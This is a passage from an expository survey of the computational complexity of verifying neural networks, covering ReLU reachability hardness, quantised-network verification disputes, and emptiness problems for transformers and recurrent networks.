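### Hardness with one layer and a fixed specification

This network has several layers and several outputs, so one might hope that simpler networks are easy to check. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness. For n variables and m clauses, the simpler network computes

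y = Σ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's three literals)

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. A literal is xᵢ, or 1 − xᵢ if the variable is negated. The specification says only that the inputs are between 0 and 1 and that y = n/2. The first sum can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and each false clause then subtracts 1. For the formula above, the network has 11 hidden neurons and a target of 2. The solution (0, 1, 1, 0) gives 2, (0, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, and setting every input to ½ gives 0.

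Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness even for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. They also prove it without the zero, using only c and −c, but this moves some of the complexity from the network to the specification. The specification then pairs each input with a second one and requires the two to add up to zero, so that equal weights on both have the same effect as a weight of zero.

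In these proofs, the specification still changes a little with the formula, because the target n/2 and the number of input constraints depend on n. Establishing the data complexity requires a specification that stays the same for every network. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) provides one, "the output is never positive", with no constraint on the inputs. Checking it is coNP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

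Their proof encodes a problem about graphs whose edges have positive or negative weights. The task is to split the vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex, and each edge contributes its weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ|, which two ReLU neurons can compute. Consider a triangle with edge weights ab = 3, ac = −2 and bc = −2. Separating a from the other two corresponds to the input (1, 0, 0), and the network outputs 3 − 2 = 1, the total weight of the edges between the groups. For any input, the output is a sum of such totals from different splits, each multiplied by a nonnegative number, so it can be positive only if some split has a positive total.

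The same hardness holds if the input region is any set with some interior and the output limit is any number t. In a network of this kind without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so if any input gives a positive output, so do inputs arbitrarily close to zero. Biases can move the neighbourhood of zero into the chosen region and shift the output by t. Froese and colleagues conclude that the intractability comes from the ReLU layer, not from the set of allowed inputs.

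When a system is described explicitly, the exponential running time of LTL model checking comes from the formula. By contrast, checking a ReLU network against linear constraints can take exponential time even for the simplest useful specification.

### Moving the specification into the network

The specifications so far have been lists of constraints that must all hold. A richer language also allows "or" and "not", as in "the output is below 0.25, or it is between 0.5 and 0.75". Sälzer and Lange point out that reachability remains in NP, because one can also guess which part of each "or" holds. (Bit-vector specifications, which refer to individual binary digits, are a separate case.)

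If the specification language allows "or", the specification can be the only source of hardness. For a network that just copies n inputs to n outputs and has no ReLU neurons, the specification can require each output to be 0 or 1 and each clause of a 3-SAT formula to hold, for example through y₁ + (1 − y₂) + y₃ ≥ 1. Deciding reachability then amounts to solving 3-SAT, with the formula encoded in the specification rather than in the network as in the earlier proofs.

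Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that any specification of this kind can be moved into the network. They consider quantifier-free linear specifications, which combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" but don't use "for all" or "there exists". Given a network N and such a specification S, they build a new network with O(|N| + |S|) neurons and a single output, which can be at least 0 exactly if N can satisfy S. They build it from the inside of the formula outwards:

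- An inequality such as y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0 becomes a neuron that computes y₁ − y₂.
- If p and q are the values for two parts of the formula, "and" becomes −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q). The result is 0 if both values are at least 0, and negative otherwise.
- "Not" becomes −p − ε, where ε is an additional input between 0 and 1, excluding 0. If p is negative, some small ε makes the result at least 0.

"Or" doesn't need a separate gadget, because "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)". If the specification is "y₁ > 0 and y₁ ≥ y₂", the strict inequality becomes y₁ − ε ≥ 0, and the new network outputs −ReLU(ε − y₁) − ReLU(y₂ − y₁). The output is 0 when y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 1, and it is −2 for every allowed ε when y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 3.

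The LTL algorithm also merges the specification with the system, but its product can be exponentially larger than the formula, while the growth here is only linear. A list of 20 constraints adds 77 neurons to a network of any size, with 20 for the inequalities and three for each of the 19 "ands".

A problem can therefore have a complicated specification in one version and a trivial one in another, at nearly the same total size. Where the model ends and the specification begins depends on how the engineer writes the problem down. For linear specifications, this means that checking networks against "the output is at least 0" is about as hard as checking them against any specification in the language, so the data complexity and the combined complexity are practically the same.

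In practice, the translation can still hide structure that makes a problem easy. Twenty constraints on the copying network amount to one linear program. After the translation, the same problem has 38 ReLU neurons and up to 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) activation patterns. A solver avoids searching through them only if it detects that all 38 neurons must output 0.

Changing the activation function can make verification harder even if the specification language stays the same. Isac and colleagues also studied networks that combine ReLU with smooth functions such as the sigmoid, e^z/(1 + e^z). They proved that, for one set of these functions, exact verification is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether that theory is decidable, and the question was still open when Isac and colleagues wrote. If the specification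 tolerates an error of ε in the output, reachability for sigmoid networks is NP-complete, like reachability for ReLU networks.

### Networks that are easier to check

The NP-hardness proofs for networks with one hidden layer use one input per variable or vertex, so the number of inputs grows with the problem. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) give a verification algorithm for these networks that takes time polynomial in the number of neurons when the number of inputs and the specification are fixed.

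Each hidden neuron switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs. These boundaries cut the input space into regions within which the network is linear. The algorithm goes through the regions and solves linear programs in each. With n neurons and d inputs, there are at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For 100 neurons and two inputs, this is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns.

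The bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, the same 100 neurons can produce about 19 trillion regions, and with 100 or more inputs, the bound is no better than 2¹⁰⁰. The method therefore suits controllers that read a few physical quantities, but not image classifiers.

Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which can have many layers. Such a network computes a list of linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. For example, max(min(x, 1), 0) limits x to the range from 0 to 1. The order of the linear functions at a point determines which one gives the output. This order changes only where two of them are equal, and N functions have fewer than N² such boundaries. For a fixed number of inputs, the running time is again polynomial in the size of the network.

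This result does not show that all ReLU networks with few inputs are easy to check. A lattice network can represent anything that a ReLU network computes, but it can be much larger, because it has to list every distinct linear function and some deep networks have exponentially more linear pieces than neurons. The lattice form thus resembles an explicit description of a system, while a deep network resembles a succinct one. Ferlez and Shoukry stress that their bounds concern the size of the network and not how much it can express.

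Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show how much such restrictions can help. Going through all regions of a network with ℓ layers, n neurons per layer and d inputs takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the length of the input. For fixed ℓ and d this is polynomial, but the exponent grows with both. For a network with one hidden layer, n = 1,000 and d = 10, an algorithm with a running time of, say, 2^d · n would need about a million steps instead of 10³⁰.

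Such an algorithm probably doesn't exist. The 2025 paper reduces a clique problem to asking whether a network's output is ever positive. The clique problem is to find k vertices of different colours that are all connected to each other, in a graph whose vertices have k colours. The network needs only one input per colour. The vertices receive numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so the sum of two inputs can identify an edge. The highest possible output is k + k(k−1)/2 if the clique exists, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. This makes the verification problem W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. W[1] is the first level of a hierarchy of problems for which researchers don't expect algorithms whose exponent is independent of the parameter. Each additional layer moves the verification problem up at least one level.

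Depth can also make the problem hard without many inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that the same question is NP-hard for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow. Each layer can fold the input line in two, so 30 hidden layers with two neurons each can produce more than a billion linear pieces.

| Fixed | Allowed to grow | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | List of linear constraints | Polynomial time |
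| Number of ReLU neurons | Everything else | Polynomial time |
| Number of inputs and layers | Neurons per layer | Polynomial time, with a high exponent |
| One hidden layer, one output | Inputs and neurons | NP-complete |
| One input | Layers | NP-hard |

Hardness depends on the question as well as the shape of the network. For deep networks with one input, it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, but easy to decide whether the output takes every real value. It does so exactly when the network, with all biases set to 0, gives a positive output for one of the inputs 1 and −1 and a negative output for the other. The biases can be ignored because the answer depends only on how the network behaves on inputs far from zero.

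Another example is whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. This question compares two runs of the layer, and deciding that no such pair exists is coNP-complete. But Froese, Grillo and Skutella give an algorithm that takes about (d+1)^d steps, times a polynomial, where d is the input dimension. For d = 5, the first factor is 7,776, however many neurons the layer has. This advantage is limited to shallow networks, since the problem becomes W-hard for networks with at least two hidden layers.

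### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 removed the support for bounds that assumed it, including some of these results. Both papers by Froese and his colleagues use the hypothesis to show that known algorithms are close to the best possible. The 2025 paper infers that no algorithm can do substantially better than going through the regions one by one. The 2024 paper infers that the problem of two inputs with the same output needs time exponential in the number of inputs and neurons together.

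The NP-hardness and W-hardness results still hold because they rest on translations that work whether or not the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. P versus NP also remains open. The W-hardness results rule out an algorithm with an exponent independent of d only if we assume that W[1] contains problems without such algorithms. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied this assumption but no longer supports it.

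The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't directly speed up verification either, because Sälzer and Lange translate formulas into networks and not networks into formulas.

### What solvers can verify

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verification tools every year on shared benchmarks. Its specifications share a common format, VNN-LIB, which uses linear constraints on inputs and outputs. The solver α,β-CROWN won every competition from 2021 to 2024, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026).

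α,β-CROWN first tries to avoid deciding which neurons are active. It calculates a range for each neuron's sum and replaces the ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If the sum is between −1 and 1, for instance, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The solver then combines these lines across all layers into linear bounds on the output. If the bounds satisfy the specification, the proof is complete. If they don't, the solver picks a neuron, treats its active and inactive cases separately, and calculates tighter bounds for each. This is a systematic search through the guesses in the NP proof. It can take exponential time, but good bounds often rule out huge numbers of activation patterns at once.

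The quality of the bounds depends on how well the solver tracks relationships between neurons' values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of two inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The sum of the two neurons is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A simpler method that stores only a range for each neuron allows both to be 2 at the same time, so it gives a range from −4 to 4. Such errors accumulate in deep networks. On a benchmark network with six layers of 256 neurons, using the simpler method for some layers shifted the final bounds by more than 700.

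Solvers can run out of memory as well as time. The weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about four gigabytes, and α,β-CROWN normally needs the whole network and its bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two processors, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds exactly the same. With this method they completed a robustness proof for the large CIFAR-100 image classifier in the 2024 competition's benchmarks. During the search, however, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes of the lines that replace each ReLU, so distributing the weights doesn't remove the main limit.

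## Quantised networks and a dispute about the source of extra hardness

The NP-completeness of reachability for ReLU networks assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Many deployed networks round heavily because engineers quantise them, restricting weights and intermediate values to a small fixed number of bits, often 4 to 8, to reduce the computing resources needed to run them. Two papers disagree about why quantisation makes verification harder. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, attribute the extra hardness to the networks, while Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, attribute it to the specification language.

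### Rounding and bit-vector specifications

A quantised neuron computes its weighted sum, divides it by a power of two, rounds down, and clips the result to the range that its bits can represent. Suppose the inputs are 5 and 3, the weights are 3 and −2, the bias is 4, and the neuron divides by 4. The sum is 15 − 6 + 4 = 13, and the output is 3 instead of the exact 3.25. In binary, dividing by 4 and rounding down shifts the digits two places to the right and drops the last two, so 1101 becomes 11.

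For this input, the rule "the output is at least 3.2" is true of the exact neuron and false of the quantised one, so a proof about the exact network doesn't carry over to the quantised network. The same problem can arise even with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues cite an attack by Jia and Rinard, who fooled the floating-point version of a network after a verifier had proved the exact version robust.

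Because quantised values are strings of bits, a specification can refer to the bits directly. Bit-vector logic does this with the operations & (and), | (or) and ~ (not), which act on each position separately, and with equality between the results. For example, this formula requires a four-bit output y to be even:

(y & 0001) = 0000

A list of linear constraints can't express this rule, because any list that allows the outputs 2 and 4 also allows 3, which lies halfway between them.

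### The argument that the network is responsible

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. Deciding whether a bit-vector formula of this kind has a solution is only NP-complete, so they concluded that the "additional hardness really comes from the quantized neural networks".

Their proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, in which each true-or-false variable comes with "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃). Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. The translation works as follows:

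1. If the formula has k "for all" variables, they have 2ᵏ combinations of values. Each variable becomes a bit-vector with one position for each combination.
2. For each "for all" variable, the network outputs a fixed pattern that lists the variable's value in every combination.
3. For each "there exists" variable, the network reads the values from an input. It keeps only as many bits as the variable may depend on and copies them across the rest of the vector.
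4. The specification evaluates the formula in all positions at once and requires the result to consist entirely of 1s.

For example, the formula ∀u ∃e: (u ∨ e) ∧ (¬u ∨ ¬e) means that for every u there is an e that differs from it. The possible values of u are 0 and 1, so its vector is 01. The input e = 10 meets the specification, since (01 | 10) & (~01 | ~10) = 11. If we swap the quantifiers to ∃e ∀u, we must choose e before knowing u. The network then reads one bit and copies it, so e is 00 or 11. These inputs give 01 and 10, neither of which is 11, so the swapped formula is false.

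With 100 "for all" variables, each vector has 2¹⁰⁰ positions. The network still needs few neurons to fill them, because adding a pattern to a shifted copy of itself doubles the number of repetitions. A hundred doublings are enough, and the part of the network for one variable needs at most 204 neurons.

The proof also relies on writing widths in binary. In unary, where a number n takes n symbols, the width alone would take 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, and the translation would no longer run in polynomial time.

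Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere show in *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width* that a formula with widths written in binary can be far smaller than the circuit it expands into. They encoded the question of whether x + y can differ from y + x, where x and y are million-bit numbers, in a 138-byte file that expanded into a 103-megabyte circuit. They also proved that full bit-vector logic, which includes shifts and arithmetic, is NP-complete with widths in unary and NEXPTIME-complete with widths in binary.

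### How shifts connect the bits

The restricted logic that Henzinger and colleagues used has no shifts or arithmetic, and it stays in NP even when widths are written in binary. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere explain why in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding*. Bitwise operations treat each position separately, and one position is enough to show that two vectors differ. Given a solution to a formula with 20 equalities, we can therefore keep one position for each equality and discard the rest, although constants other than zero need some preprocessing first. A vector of 2¹⁰⁰ bits shrinks to at most 20 bits, which are quick to check.

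This argument fails when formulas can include shifts, because a shift makes the value in one position depend on the value in another. Fröhlich and colleagues proved that, when widths are written in binary, the logic becomes PSPACE-complete if formulas can shift vectors by one place, and NEXPTIME-complete if they can shift them by any constant.

In the translation from quantified formulas, the specification contains no shifts, so the network has to supply them. This supports part of Henzinger and colleagues' claim, since the formula alone would be easier. But the network's shifts would be little use without a specification that can evaluate a formula at every position of a vector at once.

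### The argument that the specification language is responsible

Alsmann and colleagues object that the comparison with exact networks changes both the network and the specification. The NP result for exact networks uses linear constraints, while the PSPACE result for quantised networks uses bit-vector formulas. They believe many readers have misunderstood the PSPACE result. For example, *QNNVerifier* (2021), which presents a verification tool, cites it to support the claim that quantised networks are harder to verify than exact ones.

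To separate the causes, Alsmann and colleagues varied the specification language and the encoding of the width. In one version of the problem, the network is already quantised and its weights appear at full width. In the other, the input consists of an exact network and a number format, with the width in binary. This corresponds to training a network at high precision and quantising it later. Their results are:

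| Specification | Width fixed by the network | Width given separately in binary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear constraints | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Bit-vector formulas | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers; between PSPACE and NEXPTIME for general floating-point numbers |

They concluded that the richer specification language causes the increase, not quantisation. The right-hand column supports this, since replacing bit-vector formulas with linear constraints brings the problem back to NP. However, the bottom row equally supports the view that the encoding is responsible, because bit-vector specifications are no harder than linear ones if the network fixes the width.

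The extra hardness comes from the interaction between the network and the specification, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. Henzinger and colleagues remove the network and are left with an NP problem, and Alsmann and colleagues get the same result by removing the bit-vector formulas. Each comparison shows that the part removed is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The extra hardness requires a language that can evaluate exponentially many cases in parallel, an encoding that fits them into a short input, and a network that connects the cases.

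Henzinger and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They noted that their logic can express more than combinations of linear inequalities, which are the most common specifications in practice, and called for research on other specification languages.

### Why the number format matters

Alsmann and colleagues proved the PSPACE upper bound for fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary places, by constructing an automaton. It reads the inputs and outputs one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest, and stores the carries for each neuron, as in addition on paper. The size of a carry depends on the weights and the number of inputs, but not on the bit width. Each state therefore has a short description, although there are exponentially many states. This puts the emptiness problem for such automata in PSPACE, for the same reason as reachability in succinctly described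 graphs.

Floating-point numbers also have an exponent, which sets the position of the point. A computer has to line up the digits of two such numbers before adding them. If the exponents are far apart, the automaton would have to store all the digits in between, possibly exponentially many. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the format fixes the number of exponent bits. In general, the best known upper bound is NEXPTIME, which comes from guessing an exponentially long input and checking it.

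The encoding of the shifts also affects hardness. In the networks of Henzinger and colleagues, each neuron has its own shift, also written in binary, so a network can output any vector together with a copy shifted by any constant. Combined with the result of Fröhlich and colleagues on constant shifts, this makes the problem for these networks NEXPTIME-hard, not just PSPACE-hard. Henzinger and colleagues gave a matching upper bound, so this version of the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

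This doesn't contradict the PSPACE bound for fixed-point numbers, because Alsmann and colleagues represent shifts through the weights. A weight of ½ shifts a number by one place, but shifting it by a million places needs a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), which takes about a million digits to write as a fraction. Shifts by one place are still enough for PSPACE-hardness.

### Do linear specifications always have short witnesses?

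The argument that the specification language causes the extra hardness depends on the top right cell of the table. If linear constraints also became PSPACE-hard with widths in binary, the encoding could cause the jump without bit-vector formulas. Membership in NP requires a short witness that is quick to check, which here is a description of a suitable input.

When the network fixes the bit width, its weights are already written at full width, so an input is not much longer than the network's description. One can then guess an input, run the network and check the specification, whether it consists of linear constraints or a bit-vector formula.

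This guarantee fails when the width is written in binary, because an input can then be exponentially longer than the binary number for its width. Alsmann and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using a standard theorem that every linear program with a solution has one made up of short fractions. As in the proof for exact networks, they fix which neurons are active, treat the network as part of a linear program, and infer that a short input is enough.

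This argument has a gap, because the theorem concerns exact fractions and the witness has to be a number in the given format. Suppose the format has a million binary places and the specification requires the input to be 1/3. The fraction is short, but the format can't represent it. After rounding, the only solution is 0.010101…01, with a million digits. The proof also assumes that quantising the network takes polynomial time, yet writing out a weight of 1/3 in this format would take a million digits. A rounding neuron also isn't linear, even when we know it is active. If it halves its input and rounds down to a whole number, it maps both 2 and 3 to 1.

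The conclusion can still hold if we allow witnesses in compressed form. For example, "one third, rounded down to a million places" briefly describes a long number. In *Integer Linear-Exponential Programming in NP by Quantifier Elimination* (2024), Chistikov, Mansutti and Starchak studied a suitable class of problems. These are systems of linear inequalities over whole numbers that may also contain powers such as 2ˣ. Solutions can be far too long to write out in full, but deciding whether one exists is still in NP.

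*Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (Hitarth, Mansutti and Shabadi, 2025) gives an example similar to the one above. The equation 3x = 2^(2y) − 1 can force x to have exponentially many binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A short sequence of operations still describes x: compute the power of two, subtract 1 and divide by 3.

A fixed-point network fits into this framework if its weights have short, exact binary forms, such as ½ or ¾. If the format has f binary places, we multiply every value by 2ᶠ to get whole numbers. A bias of 1 becomes 2ᶠ, and if y is the result of halving x and rounding down, we write 2y ≤ x ≤ 2y + 1. Once we guess which neurons are active and which values hit the limits of the format, the problem becomes a system of the kind that Chistikov and his colleagues placed in NP.

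Weights such as 1/3 need a further argument because their rounded forms are exponentially long. For fixed-point numbers, the problem is in PSPACE, since an extra neuron can test a linear inequality and a bit-vector formula can then check that neuron's output.

For fixed-point networks with short binary weights and widths written in binary, checking linear specifications is NP-complete. Checking bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard for the same networks, because weights of 1 and ½ provide the necessary shifts. This restricted case is enough to show that the specification language affects hardness, provided that NP is smaller than PSPACE, which nobody has proved.

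### Widths in practice

Alsmann and colleagues give a practical reason for each encoding. A downloaded network may come with advice to run it at a certain width, which people write as an ordinary number. For a network already installed on a device, the width corresponds to the size of the processor's registers, so unary is more realistic.

Unary seems the better choice for most purposes, because a computer that runs the network has to store every bit of every value, and no computer can store even one number with 2¹⁰⁰ bits. For widths that hardware can handle, verifying quantised feedforward networks is therefore NP-complete with either specification language.

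The PSPACE result is therefore a poor explanation for why existing tools are slow, although Henzinger and colleagues suggested that it helps explain this. Their experiments checked the robustness of a 6-bit image classifier with 52,650 parameters, and robustness needs only linear constraints. The better of two earlier setups solved 92 of 99 problems when pixels could change by at most 1, but only one of 97 when they could change by up to 4. The group's improved encoding solved all 99 problems in the first set and 54 in the second.

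A more likely cause is the shape of the activation function. An exact ReLU has two linear pieces, while a 6-bit neuron can have up to 64 flat steps, so methods based on linear programming lose much of their advantage. This also casts doubt on the conclusion by Alsmann and colleagues that quantised verification needs no asymptotic overhead compared with exact verification, since two problems can both be NP-complete without being equally fast to solve.

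Verifying other kinds of network can be PSPACE-complete even without bit-vector formulas or binary widths. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) proves this for networks that take a graph as input and pass values along its edges. Their specifications are linear and their widths are in unary, but the smallest input that violates a specification may be a graph with exponentially many nodes.

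## Transformers, recurrent networks and agents that run in a loop

A feedforward network takes inputs of a fixed size. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and recurrent networks, which process one symbol at a time, accept sequences of any length. A verifier therefore has infinitely many inputs to consider, and the shortest one that violates the specification may be extremely long. This can make verification much harder than for feedforward networks, even with the simplest possible specification.

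That specification is "the network accepts nothing", and checking it is the emptiness problem. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) uses this problem as a baseline for verification. Suppose a transformer screens messages and should accept a message only if a value follows every key. Verifying this means looking for a message that breaks the pattern but that the transformer accepts. Emptiness is the special case in which every message counts as a violation, so rules of this kind are at least as hard to check in general. The emptiness specification is the same for every network, so any hardness has to come from the network or from how it is encoded.

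### A transformer that counts

A transformer turns each input symbol into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through several layers. In an attention layer, each position gives every other position a score and takes in information from those with high scores. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified version called a unique-hard-attention transformer, in which each position copies the vector of the single highest-scoring position. Each layer has a fixed rule for ties, which picks either the leftmost or the rightmost of the tied positions. A layer can also have a mask that hides all later positions, or all earlier ones. The network accepts the input if a weighted sum of the last position's final values is positive.

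Their main example is a network that accepts a sequence only if it contains a complete binary count. With four bits, one such sequence is:

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a # … # 1111 b #

Each block consists of four bits, a letter and the marker #. There are also rules about neighbouring letters; for example, b can come after a, but c can't. The network checks a sequence as follows:

1. Each marker collects the four bits of its own block.
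2. Each marker attends to the previous marker. A mask hides everything to its right, and the layer picks the rightmost marker that remains.
3. The marker checks that its number is one higher than the previous one. Adding 1 turns the 1s at the end into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, as in the step from 0111 to 1000. A short combination of "and", "or" and "not" can test this.
4. Each letter attends to the previous letter and checks that the pair is allowed.
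5. The first number must be 0000 and the last 1111.
6. The last position searches the sequence for a failed check and accepts if there is none.

The network's size is polynomial in the number of bits, N, but the shortest sequence it accepts has 2ᴺ blocks of N + 2 symbols each. That is 96 symbols for N = 4 and about 23 million for N = 20.

### From a counter to a computer's memory

Bergsträßer and colleagues gain another exponential by letting the counter return to 0000 after 1111. The sequence then consists of rows of 2ᴺ blocks, and the number in each block gives its column. To find the block in the same column of the previous row, a marker i scores each earlier marker j by the number of bits on which they agree:

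score(i, j) = Σₖ [bₖ(i)·bₖ(j) + (1 − bₖ(i))·(1 − bₖ(j))]

Each term is 1 if the two bits are equal and 0 otherwise. For a marker numbered 0110, a marker numbered 0100 scores 3 and another 0110 scores 4. The rightmost marker with the full score is the one in the previous row.

Each row can now represent the memory of a computer at one moment. Checking that a row follows correctly from the one before only requires comparing each block with its neighbours and with the same column in the previous row. A small transformer can therefore accept exactly the records of successful computations by a machine with 2ᴺ memory cells. Deciding whether such a record exists is EXPSPACE-hard. The formal proof uses an equivalent puzzle about filling a grid with tiles whose edges match.

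One such machine uses its 2ᴺ cells as a binary counter and stops at the highest number. This takes at least 2^(2ᴺ) steps, so the shortest sequence the transformer accepts has at least that many rows. This lower bound is more than four billion for N = 5 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for N = 6.

Exponential memory is also enough to solve the emptiness problem. Each value the network computes needs only polynomially many bits, however long the input is. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to translate any such transformer into a formula of at most exponential length in a version of LTL for finite sequences that can also refer to the past. Checking emptiness for such a formula takes memory polynomial in its length, and therefore exponential in the size of the transformer. The emptiness problem is thus EXPSPACE-complete, and so is the equivalence problem, deciding whether two transformers accept the same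 sequences.

EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE, so no algorithm can solve either problem in polynomial memory, let alone polynomial time. The stronger claim that both problems take doubly exponential time still depends on unproved assumptions. For ReLU networks, even ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm requires assuming that P differs from NP.

### Why the transformer is so small

The long count also shows how compactly a transformer can describe a set of sequences. The shortest sequence an automaton accepts is no longer than its number of states, because a shortest path never visits a state twice. An automaton equivalent to the counting transformer therefore needs at least about 2^(2ᴺ) states. The shortest sequence that an LTL formula accepts is at most exponentially longer than the formula, so an equivalent formula must have length exponential in N. Conversely, every LTL formula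 has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger.

The hardness comes from how succinctly a transformer can describe an automaton. A list of concurrent components can be exponentially shorter than the list of states, and a transformer can be doubly exponentially shorter. Searching an explicitly listed automaton takes memory logarithmic in its number of states, so with 2^(2ᴺ) states the search still needs memory on the order of 2ᴺ. Converting the transformer to an explicit automaton first would make the emptiness test simple, but the test's input could be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

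Small changes to the architecture can lower the bound from EXPSPACE to NEXPTIME. The construction needs layers that hide later positions and pick the rightmost candidate, so that each marker finds its most recent match. If every layer picks the leftmost candidate instead, a marker finds the first match in the whole sequence, and the emptiness problem is in NEXPTIME. The translation then needs only one temporal operator, "at some earlier point", and emptiness for such formulas is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. Hiding earlier positions and picking the rightmost candidate gives the same bound. NEXPTIME is probably smaller than EXPSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

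The transformers in language models use softmax attention, which mixes information from all positions instead of copying it from one. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct these transformers are at fixed precision. It is also unclear whether training ever produces such large counters, and evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such succinct solutions. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters and may be easier to verify.

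### Precision and undecidable emptiness

The problem is EXPSPACE-hard even if all values are integers with a constant number of bits. But for other kinds of transformer, whether the problem is solvable at all depends on numerical precision.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange study transformers that average over all the highest-scoring positions and receive a label for each position. If the labels contain the position's number i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i, emptiness is undecidable, even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Limiting the input length makes the problem decidable for every computable transformer, and its complexity then depends on how the limit is written in the specification. For the same class of transformers, the problem is NP-complete if the limit is in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is in binary.

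Emptiness is also decidable when arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits. It is then in NEXPTIME if the position labels repeat periodically, as they often do in practice, and NEXPTIME-hard if the labels can be arbitrary.

The NEXPTIME upper bound is consistent with the EXPSPACE result because the transformers it covers have no masks. Two positions with the same symbol and the same label get identical vectors in every layer, so the network can't distinguish their order or look up the most recent match. It can respond only to how often each combination of symbol and label occurs.

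With exact arithmetic, though, counting alone makes emptiness undecidable. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this for softmax transformers with two attention layers, no position labels and no masks. For example, such a network can test whether x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's in the input and y is the number of b's. Let n be the total number of positions, including an end marker.

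1. If all scores are equal, softmax attention computes a plain average. The first layer uses this to give every position the fractions x/n, y/n and 1/n.
2. Each position computes ReLU(x/n + s − 1), where s is 1 if its symbol is a and 0 otherwise. The result is x/n at each a and 0 everywhere else.
3. The second layer averages these values. Since x of the n positions contribute x/n each, the average is x²/n². It computes y²/n² and 1/n² in the same way.
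4. The network accepts if x²/n² − 2y²/n² − 1/n² is less than 1/n² away from 0. Multiplying by n² shows that x² − 2y² − 1 must be strictly between −1 and 1, and the only whole number there is 0.

This network accepts aaabb, because 3² = 2·2² + 1. In general, such a network accepts some input if and only if its equation has a solution. We can split equations of higher degree into quadratic ones; for example, x³ = y becomes z = x² and xz = y. In his tenth problem, Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no such method exists. The emptiness problem for these transformers is therefore undecidable.

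The proof needs more precision as the input grows. With 16 binary places, for instance, 1/n² rounds down to 0 once n exceeds 256. The fixed-precision results are therefore more relevant to a transformer on real hardware than the undecidability result.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. Bollig proves that emptiness is undecidable for recurrent networks with ReLU neurons in the hidden layer and a sigmoid output.

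The proof uses probabilistic automata, which move between states at random. Bollig's example has two states and starts in the accepting one. The symbol α sends it to the accepting state with probability 1/3 and otherwise to the other state, whereas β always makes it switch. The probability of acceptance is therefore 1/3 after α and 2/3 after αβ. A recurrent network can store such probabilities in its hidden state and update them with the same weights at every step. It has separate neurons for each symbol, and a bias of −1 turns off the neurons for every symbol except the one being read. The network accepts if the probability of acceptance reaches a threshold, such as 1/2.

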